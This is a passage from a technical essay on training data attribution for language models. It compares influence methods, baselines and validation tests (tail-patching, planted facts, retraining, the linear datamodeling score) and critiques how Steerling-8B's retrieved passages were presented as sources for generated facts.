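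PRISM's cached score kept roughly 80% of the top 5% of sequences ranked by its slower score, which uses the full gradients and curvature of the prototypes. If the top 5% contained 1,000 sequences, about 200 would be different. This overlap measures what is lost by caching, but not whether the ranking is right or whether the first sequence, which a user is most likely to read, stays in place.

As an outside check, they compared PRISM's rankings with those from EK-FAC on the whole model, which they call a strong reference and not the ground truth. The rankings overlapped substantially, and more so when PRISM corrected for curvature. This is the more important result because it suggests that the prototypes carry some of the same information as the full set of parameters. However, both methods are approximations, and the comparison covered only five contexts from very simple stories.

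Searching the cache takes little compute, but storing it takes a lot of space. With 32 active prototypes at 4 bytes each, a record takes 128 bytes, not counting its other items. For the 1.35 trillion tokens in Steerling-8B's training data, that comes to about 170 terabytes, more than 200 times the size of the model's similarity index. A developer could store only a sample of the positions, but would then miss passages outside the sample.

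### What the prototype scores leave out

The score assumes that PRISM's residual stays fixed while the prototypes move. If the residual were recomputed, it would cancel any change to the prototypes and leave every prediction the same, as in Steerling-8B. The score therefore describes how a training position affects the part of the prediction that passes through the prototypes. In the finished model, the actual prediction depends on the hidden state and the output vectors, both of which the score treats as fixed.

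The residual isn't negligible either. In the standard TinyStories model, removing it raised the loss by 0.64, so the probability of the correct token fell to about 53% of its former value on (geometric) average. Removing the prototypes instead raised the loss by 8.1. Using more prototypes at a time makes the residual less important, but gives a person more parts to read for each prediction.

The larger omission is how training changes the layers below the last one. These layers produce the hidden state and so determine which prototypes become active. For example, a passage might teach the model that "Honest Abe" refers to Lincoln, so that it activates a prototype for presidents instead of one for nicknames. The score leaves out this effect because it holds the activations fixed. Grosse and colleagues found that influence is spread evenly across layers, which suggests that such effects are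 common in ordinary models. PRISM may concentrate more of the influence near the output, but the overlap with EK-FAC is the only evidence for that so far.

Ley and colleagues acknowledge that retraining could change the hidden states and the choice of prototypes. They argue that retraining is only one possible standard, and that it is also useful to know which prototypes a training example and an output share and what effect changing those prototypes has. This argument is fair for an engineer who wants to suppress a prototype and see which text it came from. But they ask in their introduction which training data made an output likely, and retraining is the relevant test for that question. They call for retraining studies as a next step, and a model with 124 million parameters is small enough to make such studies practical.

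## Testing whether the traced examples mattered

A trace produces a list of passages that usually looks sensible, because most methods find text on roughly the right subject. Retraining the model without each passage in turn takes too much compute, so researchers test whether the passages mattered with less demanding checks, the simplest of which need no training.

### Random passages and plain text search

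Suppose a trace of the Lincoln sentence returns ten passages, and a judge finds that seven of them are about presidents. That result means little until the judge has also scored ten random passages from the same corpus and ten that BM25 found by counting shared words. Beating the random passages shows that the method's ranking contains some information, and beating BM25 as well shows that the method found something beyond shared wording. This check can't establish that the passages influenced the model, since the judge only reads text, but it can show that a compute-heavy method does no better than a simple one.

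*DATE-LM* runs this comparison on three practical tasks, one of which is choosing pretraining data for a model with a billion parameters. From an early checkpoint, training on randomly chosen text gave an average benchmark score of 46.73. Text chosen by BM25 gave 47.49, and text chosen by comparing gradients gave 47.56 but took about eleven times as much computation. From a later checkpoint, the two methods tied at 50.26. A classifier that rates how educational a page is, without using the model being trained, did better than both methods from each checkpoint.

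Another test is to find fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless conversations. With Llama-3.1-8B, comparing hidden states scored 0.989 out of 1. When the researchers added dangerous requests with safe replies, such as refusals, to the harmless data, that score fell to 0.585, and the score for LESS, a gradient method, fell from 0.627 to 0.372. The score for WildGuard, a classifier trained to recognise harmful text, hardly changed (0.827 to 0.817). The attribution methods had flagged many of the refusals, which resemble unsafe conversations in style but have the opposite intent.

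The remaining job is tracing facts. To stop methods from succeeding on shared words alone, the researchers swapped names in the supporting documents, for example putting Google in place of Microsoft, and trained the models on the altered facts. The scores below give the share of supporting documents that each method ranked in its top 50:

| | Pythia-1B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
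| BM25 | 0.305 | 0.236 | 0.313 |
| Hidden-state similarity | 0.376 | 0.552 | 0.625 |
| Raw gradient product | 0.466 | 0.465 | 0.226 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.493 | 0.584 | 0.626 |
| EK-FAC | 0.465 | 0.485 | – |

In these *DATE-LM* results, hidden-state similarity, one of the baselines, tied with the best gradient method on the largest model and beat EK-FAC on Llama-3.2-1B. The paper's conclusion that attribution methods consistently beat both kinds of baseline here is therefore too strong. The results are mildly encouraging for similarity search like Steerling-8B's, except that Steerling-8B's index holds another model's vectors.

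### One more training step

A cheap way to intervene is to take the finished model, train it for one more step on the traced passages, and see how much the probability of the output changes. Researchers call this a tail-patch test. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, used it on two small models, one trained on Wikipedia abstracts and one on old books from Project Gutenberg. Each model wrote sentences, and each attribution method picked the $k$ training passages that it ranked highest for a sentence $x$. The score is the relative change in the sentence's probability:

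$$\tau_k = \frac{|p_{\text{after}}(x) - p_{\text{before}}(x)|}{p_{\text{before}}(x)}$$

If the extra step takes a sentence from one in a million to two in a million, the score is 100%.

| Score (%) | Wikipedia, 1 passage | Wikipedia, 10 passages | Books, 1 passage | Books, 10 passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.6 | 8.8 | 42.9 | 50.0 |
| BM25 | 159.1 | 57.0 | 75.7 | 103.0 |
| Text-vector search (Gecko) | 43.5 | 29.9 | 127.5 | 215.8 |
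| TrackStar | 3.9 | 8.9 | 61.7 | 56.2 |
| DABGO | 133.8 | 77.7 | 98.3 | 355.1 |

Berdoz and colleagues propose DABGO, which trains one copy of the model slightly towards the output and another slightly away from it, then ranks training passages by how much their loss differs between the two copies.

The random row is the baseline for the other results, and it shows that almost any passage shifts a sentence's probability by about half in the book model. TrackStar's 56.2 is therefore hardly a success. For a single Wikipedia passage, a plain word search had the largest effect. Chang and colleagues had found that TrackStar, an influence method, was better than BM25 at changing an eight-billion-parameter model's predictions, so the ranking of methods evidently depends on the model and the text.

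The absolute value in the formula also hides the direction of the change. A passage that lowers the sentence's probability by half gets the same score as one that raises it by half.

A deeper limitation is that the tail-patch test trains the model again on a passage it has already learned from, whereas influence concerns how the model would differ if it had never seen the passage. For one small step of ordinary gradient descent, the change in the output's log-probability is approximately the step size times the dot product of the two gradients, with no correction for curvature, so the test favours methods that ignore curvature. In the two-parameter example from the previous section, a step on passage A would have five times the effect of a step on passage B, even though the influence formula ranked B higher.

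Berdoz and colleagues checked the test against retraining. For four sentences from the book model, they removed the top 20, 50 or 100 passages picked by each method and retrained the model from scratch. Removing DABGO's passages raised the loss on the sentences more than removing those picked by BM25, Gecko or TrackStar. This supports the test, though four sentences are a small sample.

### Planting examples with a known effect

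Yu and colleagues taught Qwen3.5-4B invented facts, including functions that always return the same value. The function names were new tokens, so the model could only have learned the right answers from the planted documents. For a function covered by $N$ planted documents, a method's score was the share of those documents that it ranked in its top $N$.

TRAK, an influence method that works on compressed gradients, scored about 0.9 with one document per function, and EK-FAC scored 0.70. With 50 differently worded documents per function, TRAK's score fell below 0.1 and EK-FAC's fell to 0.45. When the researchers added distractors, documents phrased like the test question but describing a different function, TRAK's score dropped to almost zero regardless of how many documents taught each function.

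Yu and colleagues found two reasons. One is averaging. A document of 200 tokens may state the fact in only four of them, and an average over the whole document mostly reflects the other 196. The other reason lies in the ordinary loss, $-\log p$. Its gradient is a scaled-down version of the gradient of the negative log-odds:

$$\nabla\big(-\log p\big) = (1-p)\,\nabla\Big(-\log \frac{p}{1-p}\Big)$$

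If the model has learned the planted answer well enough to give it a probability of 0.99, the factor $1-p$ shrinks that token's gradient to a hundredth of its size, while a token with a probability of 0.2 keeps 80% of its gradient. The standard score therefore gives the least weight to the words the model has learned best, which are often the ones a user wants to trace.

The remedy is to compute gradients from the log-odds and count only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. For one model trained with distractors, the raw gradient product had a recall of 0.01. Counting only the top tokens raised recall to 0.30, switching to log-odds alone raised it to 0.35, and doing both raised it to 1.00. So an influence method can fail because of how it adds up token scores, even when the scores for the right tokens contain the needed information.

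But planted facts are easier to trace than most real ones. Their names are distinctive, their answers are single tokens, and the models learn them in a short fine-tuning run instead of among a trillion other tokens. A method that fails on planted facts is probably unreliable, but one that succeeds may still fail on the Lincoln sentence.

*Learned, Then Lost* (2026) describes how to plant a passage during pretraining. The experimenters trained identical copies of a model for 199 steps. At step 200 they changed the text in one row of one batch, so any immediate difference between the copies came from that text. One passage is about Jimmie Nicol, whose name appears four times in the training corpus, and another is about the invented Gizmo Harrington, whose name never appears. Both are 194 tokens long, and the experimenters matched their effects on the batch's gradient to within 0.14%, because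 otherwise one passage might have had more effect simply by causing a larger update.

### Removing a group and training again

Removing real passages is closer to the definition of influence, but one passage rarely has a measurable effect, so researchers remove many at once. They need to compare the result with what happens when they remove a random group of the same size, because losing any data changes a model a little.

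Yu and colleagues removed the passages that each method ranked highest from FTRACE-TREX, a collection of facts with the passages that state them. They then retrained with eight random seeds and measured how much factual accuracy fell. With the standard scores, the largest removals lowered accuracy by 8% for TRAK and 30% for EK-FAC. With log-odds gradients, the drop was 40% for TRAK, and 46% for EK-FAC when it also used only the top tokens. The improvement on planted facts therefore carried over to real ones, at least partly. Using only the top tokens made little difference here, perhaps because the evidence was spread over more of each passage.

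In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) added a step that most such experiments lack. They removed every training sentence with a certain property, such as containing a reflexive pronoun ("The boy hurt himself"), and trained a second model on the rest. They kept only the test sentences that the full model got right and the second model got wrong, meaning that the second model rated a wrong version, such as "The boy hurt herself", at least as likely as the correct one. The second model's failures are good evidence that the full model learned what it needed for these test sentences from the removed group. The researchers then tested whether influence functions ranked that group highly. They used GPT-2-style models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens, and also tested facts such as the capital of Poland.

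To isolate the property, they subtracted each training sentence's influence on the wrong version from its influence on the right one:

$$\Delta I(z) = I(z, \text{right}) - I(z, \text{wrong})$$

This is like taking a page's influence on "16" in the Lincoln sentence and subtracting its influence on "15". For a page about presidents in general, the two would mostly cancel out.

The top-ranked sentences were relevant on average, but some lacked the property itself, and the proportion that had it varied with the property, the method and the size of the model. Sentences without the property may still have influenced the model. Sindlinger and colleagues mention an experiment in which Dai and colleagues removed the influential sentences that did *not* contain the grammatical pattern in question, and accuracy fell further than when they removed the same number of random sentences. Models can evidently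 learn a pattern from indirect evidence, so a person who judges a trace by reading it may reject passages that mattered.

Removing a group can't show which of its members did the work. For that, researchers need many different removals.

### The linear datamodeling score

The linear datamodeling score measures how well an attribution method predicts the effects of training on different subsets of the data. An experimenter draws random, equally sized subsets of the training data, trains a model on each, and records a quantity such as the log-probability of "16". The attribution method predicts this quantity by adding up its scores for the passages in each subset. The linear datamodeling score is the Spearman correlation between the predicted and recorded values, which compares their order, averaged over many outputs.

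Here is an invented case with four passages. An attribution method predicts that removing A will change the log-probability of "16" by −0.30, removing B by −0.10, removing C by −0.05 and removing D by +0.05. The experimenter removes every possible pair and trains six models:

| Removed | Predicted change | Observed change | Predicted rank | Observed rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | −0.40 | −0.32 | 1 | 2 |
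| A, C | −0.35 | −0.41 | 2 | 1 |
| A, D | −0.25 | −0.20 | 3 | 4 |
| B, C | −0.15 | −0.22 | 4 | 3 |
| B, D | −0.05 | +0.03 | 5 | 6 |
| C, D | 0.00 | −0.04 | 6 | 5 |

Every rank is off by one, so the squared differences $d^2$ add up to 6. With $n = 6$ subsets, the correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{36}{210} \approx 0.83$$

That would be an excellent score for a neural network. But the score depends only on ranks, so it would be the same if every prediction were ten times too large. It also measures predictions about whole subsets, so it can be high even when the passage at the top of a user's list is the wrong one.

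Adding up scores also assumes that each passage's effect doesn't depend on which other passages are present. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out that two training sets can give every passage the same individual score and still respond differently when several passages are removed together. A sum can't express these joint effects. The linear datamodeling score tests how useful individual scores are for additive predictions, which is narrower than testing whether someone understands how the data produced the output.

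### Noise between training runs

Two models trained on the same data will differ if their random starting parameters or batch order differ. If an experimenter removes a passage and retrains once, any change in the model may be due to this randomness alone.

Suppose that removing a passage lowers the logit of "16" by 0.05 on average, and that the logit varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.2. The experimenter trains $n$ models with the passage and $n$ without it. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is $0.2\sqrt{2/n}$. For the shift to equal two standard errors,

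$$0.05 = 2 \times 0.2 \times \sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}, \qquad n = 128$$

Testing one passage therefore takes 256 training runs. Even then, the measured difference would exceed two standard errors only about half the time, because two standard errors equal 0.05 and the measured difference varies around that same value. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 250 runs on each side. The main practical reason for testing groups is that they can require far fewer runs. If removing a whole group shifts the logit by 0.5, ten times as much, the experimenter needs only a hundredth as many runs, or about two on each side.

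Noise also lowers the linear datamodeling score of a good method. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, use a formula that Charles Spearman worked out in 1904. Let $\lambda$ be the variance between runs on the same subset divided by the variance that the choice of subset causes. With $R$ runs per subset, a true correlation $\rho$ shrinks to

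$$\rho_R = \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1 + \lambda/R}}$$

They measured a typical $\lambda$ of 3.43 for a small image classifier and 0.39 for GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. With these values, a method with a true correlation of 0.80 would score 0.38 on the images with one run per subset and 0.62 with the customary five. On the Wikipedia text, it would score 0.68 with one run and 0.77 with five. (The formula is for ordinary correlation, but rank correlation behaves much the same here.) Comparing two methods' scores across papers is therefore risky unless the experiments had similar noise.

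Vary and colleagues measure the noise and correct for it. They train at least two models on each subset, measure how much the models disagree, and subtract the variance due to noise. This reproduced the usual five-run score with a fifth to a half as many training runs. A separate correction for using few subsets made 32 subsets about as accurate as 96. These savings help with small models, but the test still needs dozens of complete training runs.

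### Influence on a distribution of models

Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, propose to treat the variation between runs as part of the answer. A training set, on this view, determines a probability distribution over finished models, and each run draws one model from it. The influence of a passage is the difference between the distributions with and without it:

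$$\text{influence}(z) = \Delta\big(\mu_{\text{with } z},\ \mu_{\text{without } z}\big)$$

Here $\mu$ is the distribution of some measurement, such as a logit, over possible runs. The difference $\Delta$ can be the change in the mean, the change in the variance or the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the values of one distribution would have to move to turn it into the other.

The choice of measure can change the result. In a hypothetical example, every run with a certain page in the training data ends with the logit of "16" exactly 2 above that of "15". Without the page, the gap is 5 in half the runs and −1 in the other half. The mean gap is 2 in both cases, so the page has no influence on the mean. Yet half of the models trained without the page would give the wrong number, "15", the higher logit. The Wasserstein distance between the two sets of runs is 3, because every run's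 value has to move by 3 to turn one set into the other.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a milder case in a small regression problem. One example had the most influence on the mean, and a different one had the most influence by Wasserstein distance. Removing the second example moved the mean only modestly but made the models much less certain. They also found images of handwritten digits that mainly affected the variance, and confirmed this by retraining.

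They also give a better justification for influence functions than the derivation that assumes the loss has a single lowest point. They prove that, under certain assumptions, influence functions approximate the result of differentiating through a long training run, even when the loss has many low points. This helps explain the method's successes, but the approximation can still be poor for a particular model that stopped training early.

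The distributional view is probably the right way to judge whether a passage influenced an output when the claim is about what the data tends to teach. But a user who asks about an answer from Steerling-8B is asking about one particular model, and nobody is going to train the others that the same data could have produced.

### Exact influence for one particular model

Li, Zhao and colleagues tested influence functions on several tasks and found that they performed poorly in most settings (*Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, 2024). They give three reasons: approximating the inverse curvature matrix introduces errors, fine-tuning may stop before the model's loss reaches a low point, and a change in a model's parameters need not produce a matching change in its behaviour. They consider the last reason the most fundamental.

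*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) helps to separate these explanations because the first two don't apply to it. It fixes the starting parameters and the order of the batches, so that the training data alone determines the finished model. It then gives every training example a weight $w_i$, normally 1, and calculates the exact derivative of the output $f$ with respect to each weight. To do this, it works backwards through training from the finished model. At each step, it calculates how the weights of the examples in that batch affected the update, and how the update affected the output through all the later steps. Adding up these effects gives the derivative without inverting a curvature matrix or assuming that training reached a minimum of the loss.

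Setting a weight to 0 removes an example, so the predicted effect of removing a set $S$ is

$$\Delta f \approx -\sum_{i \in S} \frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i}$$

Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC by removing random sets of 1% of the training data and retraining. For Gemma-2B, fine-tuned on instructions by training a small number of added parameters, MAGIC's linear datamodeling score was 0.97, while EK-FAC and TRAK did no better than guessing. For an image classifier, MAGIC scored 0.96 and the older methods about 0.25. MAGIC's predictions got worse as more of the data was removed, up to 20%, because its straight-line approximation holds only for small changes.

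These results suggest that approximation caused much of the poor performance of older influence methods, at least when the outcome is a loss. They don't fully answer Li and colleagues' third objection, which is about behaviour. Removing training examples can change the loss on a refusal exactly as predicted while the model still refuses as before.

The comparison is also slightly unfair to the older methods. With the random seed fixed, MAGIC can predict effects specific to one training run, which methods designed for the average run cannot. Ilyas and Engstrom note that averaging MAGIC's results over several seeds would give predictions for the average run as well.

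MAGIC needs a separate backward pass through training for each output, which takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. Tracing one sentence from Steerling-8B would take more computation than three pretraining runs. MAGIC also requires training to be smooth, meaning a small change in a weight has a small and steady effect, and standard training often isn't. A few hundred steps of ordinary training beforehand can fix this, but MAGIC then can't trace anything the model learned in those steps.

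Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, tried to share computation among many outputs. They fine-tuned a 92-million-parameter model on 2,048 chunks of simple stories and traced single tokens, then retrained it 300 times for each test. The full method, with a separate backward pass for each of 500 tokens, scored 0.995 after 1% of the data was removed. Their best method for sharing passes scored 0.55 with 100 passes for all 500 tokens and 0.39 with 50. For an image classifier, even the full method scored 0.91 after 1% of the data was removed and 0.78 after 5% was removed.

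*Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) uses the underlying technique to choose training data and reports that it works on models of up to two billion parameters. *GUILD* (2026) applies MAGIC to demonstrations used to train a policy by imitation. For language models, the near-perfect scores come from fine-tuning on fairly small datasets. Ilyas and Engstrom start from a pretrained model, as do Chen and colleagues, so their traces leave out pretraining, when Steerling-8B would have been trained on text about both Lincoln and the scarecrow.

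### Signs of a failed trace

Some failures can be detected without retraining. If the Lincoln sentence, the scarecrow joke and a proof about the square root of 2 all return the same few passages, the ranking depends on those passages rather than on the outputs. This often happens because some passages have very large gradients, which give them high scores with almost everything. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) explains that LESS compares gradients by their cosine so that long answers don't dominate the ranking through gradient size. In the fact-tracing results from *DATE-LM* for the largest model, the cosine found nearly three times as many supporting documents as the raw product.

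However, the cosine divides out the gradient's size, and a passage with a large gradient may really have changed the model more. The scores still give a useful ranking, but they no longer estimate the size of an effect.

A method can also rank training examples highly because they share words with the output. To check for this, an engineer can reword the output without changing its meaning, for example to "Lincoln was America's sixteenth president", and trace it again. Some change in the ranking is normal because influence depends on wording. But if the two lists of top examples have nothing in common, and BM25 produces nearly the same list for each wording, the method is probably just matching words, which BM25 does with less compute. The refusals in the safety data provide the same kind of test for style.

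The most serious sign of a problem is that removing the top passages changes nothing. An engineer should first calculate how small a shift the experiment could have detected. With three runs on each side and the standard deviation of 0.2 from above, two standard errors of the difference come to 0.33, so a real shift of 0.05 would be lost in the noise. The model may also have learned the same thing from other passages. If the experiment was sensitive enough and removing a random group has just as much effect, the trace has failed as a claim about influence.

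### Which checks Steerling-8B's traces have had

Madsen and colleagues report the index recall for Steerling-8B's retrieved passages, but this is not one of the checks above. They also show examples, but without random passages or BM25 results for comparison. Guide Labs has not reported an extra training step, planted passages, a removal experiment or a linear datamodeling score for these traces.

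The paper's claim of similarity doesn't require retraining to test, but Guide Labs's earlier claims of influence do. The company clearly knows the difficulty, because it co-wrote the PRISM paper, in which Ley and colleagues warn that influence estimates can fail to match the results of retraining and can mix a passage's effect with training noise.

The 1.5-billion-parameter version that Guide Labs trained for its design experiments is small enough to retrain with invented facts planted in its data or a group of chunks removed. For the full model, a tail-patch test needs only a copy of the parameters and one training step. Guide Labs could run it on the three passages retrieved for the advice about putting all one's savings into a single stock, on three random passages about personal finance, and on three that BM25 found. If the retrieved passages changed the probability of "systemic risk"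 no more than the random ones did, their similarity score of 0.96 would not indicate where the model picked up the wrong term.

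## Tracing a factual statement to its source

"Abraham Lincoln was the 16th president" is a good test of the whole procedure because anyone can look up the fact. A successful trace should lead to training text that contains this fact, and a reader can check whether it does.

### The token that carries the fact

The truth of the sentence depends on very few of its tokens. Replacing "the" with "our" changes little, but replacing "16" with "17" makes the sentence false, so "16" is the token to trace. (Steerling-8B fills gaps in a block and need not work from left to right. If it wrote "16th president" first and the name afterwards, the fact would depend on "Lincoln" instead.)

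Before looking for a source, it is worth checking that the model used Lincoln's name to choose the number. Madsen and colleagues describe a way to do this, called input attribution. It starts from the mask token, which stands for a hidden word, and moves its vector in $S$ small steps to the vector of the real word. At each step it measures how the logit responds:

$$\phi(x, y) = \frac{1}{S} \sum_{s=1}^{S} (T_x - T_{\text{mask}})^{\top} \nabla_{T^{(s)}} \ell_y$$

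Here $T_x$ is the vector of the input token $x$, and $T^{(s)}$ is the point reached at step $s$. A high score for "Lincoln" means the name raised the logit of "16". But the name might raise the logits of all small numbers, so it is better to use the difference $\ell_{16} - \ell_{17}$. If "Lincoln" hardly affects that difference, the model was probably picking a number that would be plausible for any president, and there may be no source to find for the fact.

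### Why "US presidents" fits the wrong number too

The model computes its concept activations before it picks the number, so "16" and "17" share one list of active concepts. The preference for "16" comes from how each concept's vector treats the two tokens:

$$\ell_{16} - \ell_{17} = \sum_i k_i K_i^{\top}(W_{16} - W_{17}) + \sum_j u_j U_j^{\top}(W_{16} - W_{17}) + \varepsilon^{\top}(W_{16} - W_{17})$$

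The vector for "US presidents" is the same in every text. If it favoured "16" over "17", the model's predictions would improve after Lincoln's name and worsen just as much after the name of Andrew Johnson, the 17th president. Training on text about all the presidents is therefore unlikely to make the vector favour any one number, so the correct number has to come from something that varies with the name.

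In the earlier worked example, the logit of "16" was 6.0. Suppose that the logit of "17" at the same position is 3.6:

| | "16" | "17" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known concepts | 2.1 | 2.1 | 0.0 |
| Unknown concepts | 3.4 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| Residual | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Logit | 6.0 | 3.6 | 2.4 |

The difference of 2.4 makes "16" about 11 times as likely as "17". The known concepts cover 92% of the score for "16" but contribute nothing to the choice between the two numbers. These figures are invented and extreme, but they show how a list of named concepts can have high coverage and still leave out the fact.

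A concept for Lincoln himself would do better. *The FineWeb Concept Atlas* (Guide Labs, 2026) describes a newer library of 16,790 concepts, which adds "entity" concepts for particular people, places and organisations. A Lincoln concept could favour "16". But its vector would also be fixed, so it would favour "16" even when the model was stating how many sons Lincoln had, which was four.

The labels don't depend on whether a chunk is true. A chunk that calls Lincoln the 17th president should get the same Atlas labels as one that gives the right number. In the newer library, "matter-of-fact" applies to 84% of chunks and "Informational" to 80%, and both fit the false sentence. Guide Labs reports that Steerling-8B detects known concepts with an AUC of 96.2%, which means that, given one text with a concept and one without it, the model scores the first higher about 96% of the time. So "US presidents"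 will probably be just as active as it should be for a text about Lincoln's presidency, even if the text gets the number wrong.

### Searching for the number

An exact-match search, such as the one OLMoTrace runs for the OLMo models, should use a phrase that includes both the name and the number, and should then be repeated with "17th" as the number. If the true version appears thousands of times and the false one a dozen times, that is a strong hint about what the model learned from its training data. However, the counts miss every rewording and include irrelevant matches, such as the chess club minutes.

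The similarity search works better if the sentence is its own chunk, because the number has less effect on the results in a longer chunk. Here too it helps to repeat the search with "17th" in place of the original number. If both searches return the same passages, the search has matched the topic but not the fact. Influence scores need the same comparison between the two numbers.

None of these scores shows that a passage states the fact, so that has to be checked separately. Chang and colleagues automated the check with an entailment model, a network trained to predict whether one text implies another. The model scored how well each passage implied the claim, three sentences at a time, and the researchers counted a score of 0.5 or more as support. Checking the results by hand, they found a false positive rate of 13% and a false negative rate of 11%. About half of the errors were borderline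 cases where a passage implied a fact without strictly stating it. The auction catalogue that mentions fifteen presidents before Lincoln might well be such a case. An entailment model is accurate enough to sort thousands of passages, but a person should still read the few that a trace presents as sources.

### Guide Labs' presidents example

The Obama example in Guide Labs' March post is very similar to the Lincoln sentence. The post pairs the example with an article about Lincoln that includes the line "Abraham Lincoln was the 16th President of the United States."

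It matters which text the model wrote because both give a president's number. In the post's other examples, the generated text comes before the retrieved passages. The later texts also look like copied web pages, with words run together ("financialchoices") or leftover "Continue reading" links. So the model wrote the sentence about Obama, and the search returned the article about Lincoln.

The article would be an excellent source for the sentence about Lincoln, but it doesn't support the one about the 44th president, because neither Lincoln's number nor Obama's can be worked out from the other. The search found a text with the right topic and the right kind of statement, but a different fact.

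One popular article about the wrong president is no evidence for Guide Labs' broader conclusion that presidential knowledge "emerges from overlapping political coverage, historical analysis, and comparative studies", though that may be true of the model. The same post lists "factual grounding" among the benefits of tracing, because learning that a claim comes from a poor or outdated source is the first step towards correcting it. But if the model had called Obama the 43rd president, the search would probably have returned the same article about Lincoln, and an engineer who corrected or deleted it would have had no reason to expect the error to go away.

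### Passages that state a fact and passages that teach it

Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, named this task fact tracing and built the first benchmarks for it. They fine-tuned mT5-base, a model with about 580 million parameters, on about 1.5 million examples made from Wikipedia sentences. To know which examples had taught the model a fact, they kept only facts that it got wrong before fine-tuning and right afterward.

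Each method's score is its mean reciprocal rank. For each fact, a method gets 1 if the passage it ranks first states the fact, 1/4 if the first such passage is in fourth place, and so on. The score is the average over all the facts. BM25, which searches by words, scored 0.78. Comparing hidden states scored 0.64, and TracIn, which adds up gradient products from several points in training, scored 0.49. BM25 scored highest even though the other methods had the easier task of ranking only a shortlist that was sure to include the right passages.

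TracIn's score rose to 0.62 when it used gradients from mT5's original pretraining, even though the model still got these facts wrong after that pretraining. If TracIn detected where the model learned a fact, it should do better with gradients from the training run in which the model learned it. The result suggests that TracIn was partly finding related text.

The order reversed on invented facts, where BM25 scored 0.88 and both other methods scored almost 1. Akyürek and colleagues called the same invented entity by different names in different sentences, such as "entity-4" and "IV-entity", so that a question and its source shared fewer words. The invented facts also avoided saturation, in which gradients shrink for anything a model has already learned.

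*FASTTRACK* (2024) gives examples of how each type of method fails. For a claim about the monthly visitors to a company's network, the first passage BM25 returned supported the claim, the second contradicted it and the third was unrelated. Gradient methods can give high scores to training examples with the same missing word, because these produce similar gradients. For the Lincoln sentence, these could include any text where the model had to fill in "16", such as the notice about the diner at exit 16.

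Chang and colleagues then took the comparison to pretraining. They traced 5,415 facts through all 160 billion tokens of C4, the web collection on which they had trained their eight-billion-parameter model. Their figures show how far support and influence diverged for BM25, the text encoder Gecko and their own influence method, TrackStar:

| | BM25 | Gecko | TrackStar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean reciprocal rank | 0.687 | 0.636 | 0.338 |
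| Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | 84.5% | 82.6% | 51.5% |
| Change in the fact's probability after one more training step on a passage | +0.83% | +0.54% | +2.11% |

Better searching would not eliminate the difference between the passages that support a fact and those that influence the model. In a smaller test on Wikipedia sentences, training on sentences known to state the fact raised its probability by 0.52%, while training on the sentences TrackStar selected raised it by 0.90%.

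Gecko's result shows that similarity search can find the right fact among hundreds of millions of passages by comparing text vectors. But Gecko was trained to match questions with relevant passages, whereas Steerling-8B's index uses an encoder that Guide Labs fine-tuned to predict topic labels. Predicting topics rarely requires distinguishing "16th" from "44th", which may be why the Obama sentence led to Lincoln.

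The passages that TrackStar ranked highly help explain the difference between support and influence. The model correctly gave "Addis Ababa" as the place where Alemayehu Shumye died. The top passage was about a different person, a political scientist called Alemayehu Mariam, so the model may have guessed an Ethiopian city from the first name. In another case, the model gave Dutch as a man's native language, and the top passage mentioned that he was born in Amsterdam. Both answers are reasonable inferences, but neither passage states the fact. Other results were noise, such as a video game podcast for the claim that Cadillac began in Detroit.

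Tracing results also depend on how well known the fact is. When a fact's two entities appeared together in 100 to 1,000 passages of C4, close to 40% of TrackStar's top ten passages stated the fact, and another 40% at least partly matched one of the entities. The share that stated the fact was lower for facts with more than 10,000 such passages. Chang and colleagues attribute this partly to odd prompts and partly to saturation, since a model learns very common facts early. Lincoln's number is surely among the most common facts on the web, so an influence method may be least helpful for the sort of sentence that people choose to demonstrate tracing.

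### Facts and calculations

Searching the training data for a passage that states the answer makes sense only if the model memorized the answer. A model that writes "Lincoln died at 56" may have memorized his age at death, or it may have subtracted his birth year, 1809, from the year he died, 1865.

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, compared factual questions with simple mathematical ones in Cohere's Command R models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. For each model, they used EK-FAC influence functions to rank 5 million training documents, about 2.5 billion tokens, for 40 questions of each kind. They then looked for the answer to each question in its top 500 documents.

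The researchers found the answer to 55% of the factual questions for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one, probably because the larger model's questions, such as when the Beinecke Library opened, were more obscure. Some of the documents gave the answer in Spanish or Portuguese, which an English word search could easily have missed. For the mathematical questions, they found the answer only twice with the smaller model and never with the larger one, though the sample contained answers to some of the steps.

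The influential documents for mathematics showed how to do the calculation. For questions about the slope of a line, they included code and formulas for

$$m = \frac{y_2 - y_1}{x_2 - x_1}$$

with other numbers or none. A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others, whereas most factual questions depended on different documents. The researchers checked that this wasn't just a matter of similar wording, by using questions that looked alike but needed no reasoning, and most of the correlation disappeared.

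This is good evidence that we should look for different things in the two cases. A page on subtraction could be the right result for a calculated age, but it would be useless for Lincoln's number. The percentages are less reliable. The sample was a small part of the training data, so many pages that state a fact were never candidates. Each model also got half of its factual questions wrong, so 55% isn't a success rate for tracing correct answers. Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have memorized their mathematical answers from rare documents that the sample missed. They consider this unlikely for sums with small numbers, and I see no reason to disagree.

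### Removing the fact and keeping the topic

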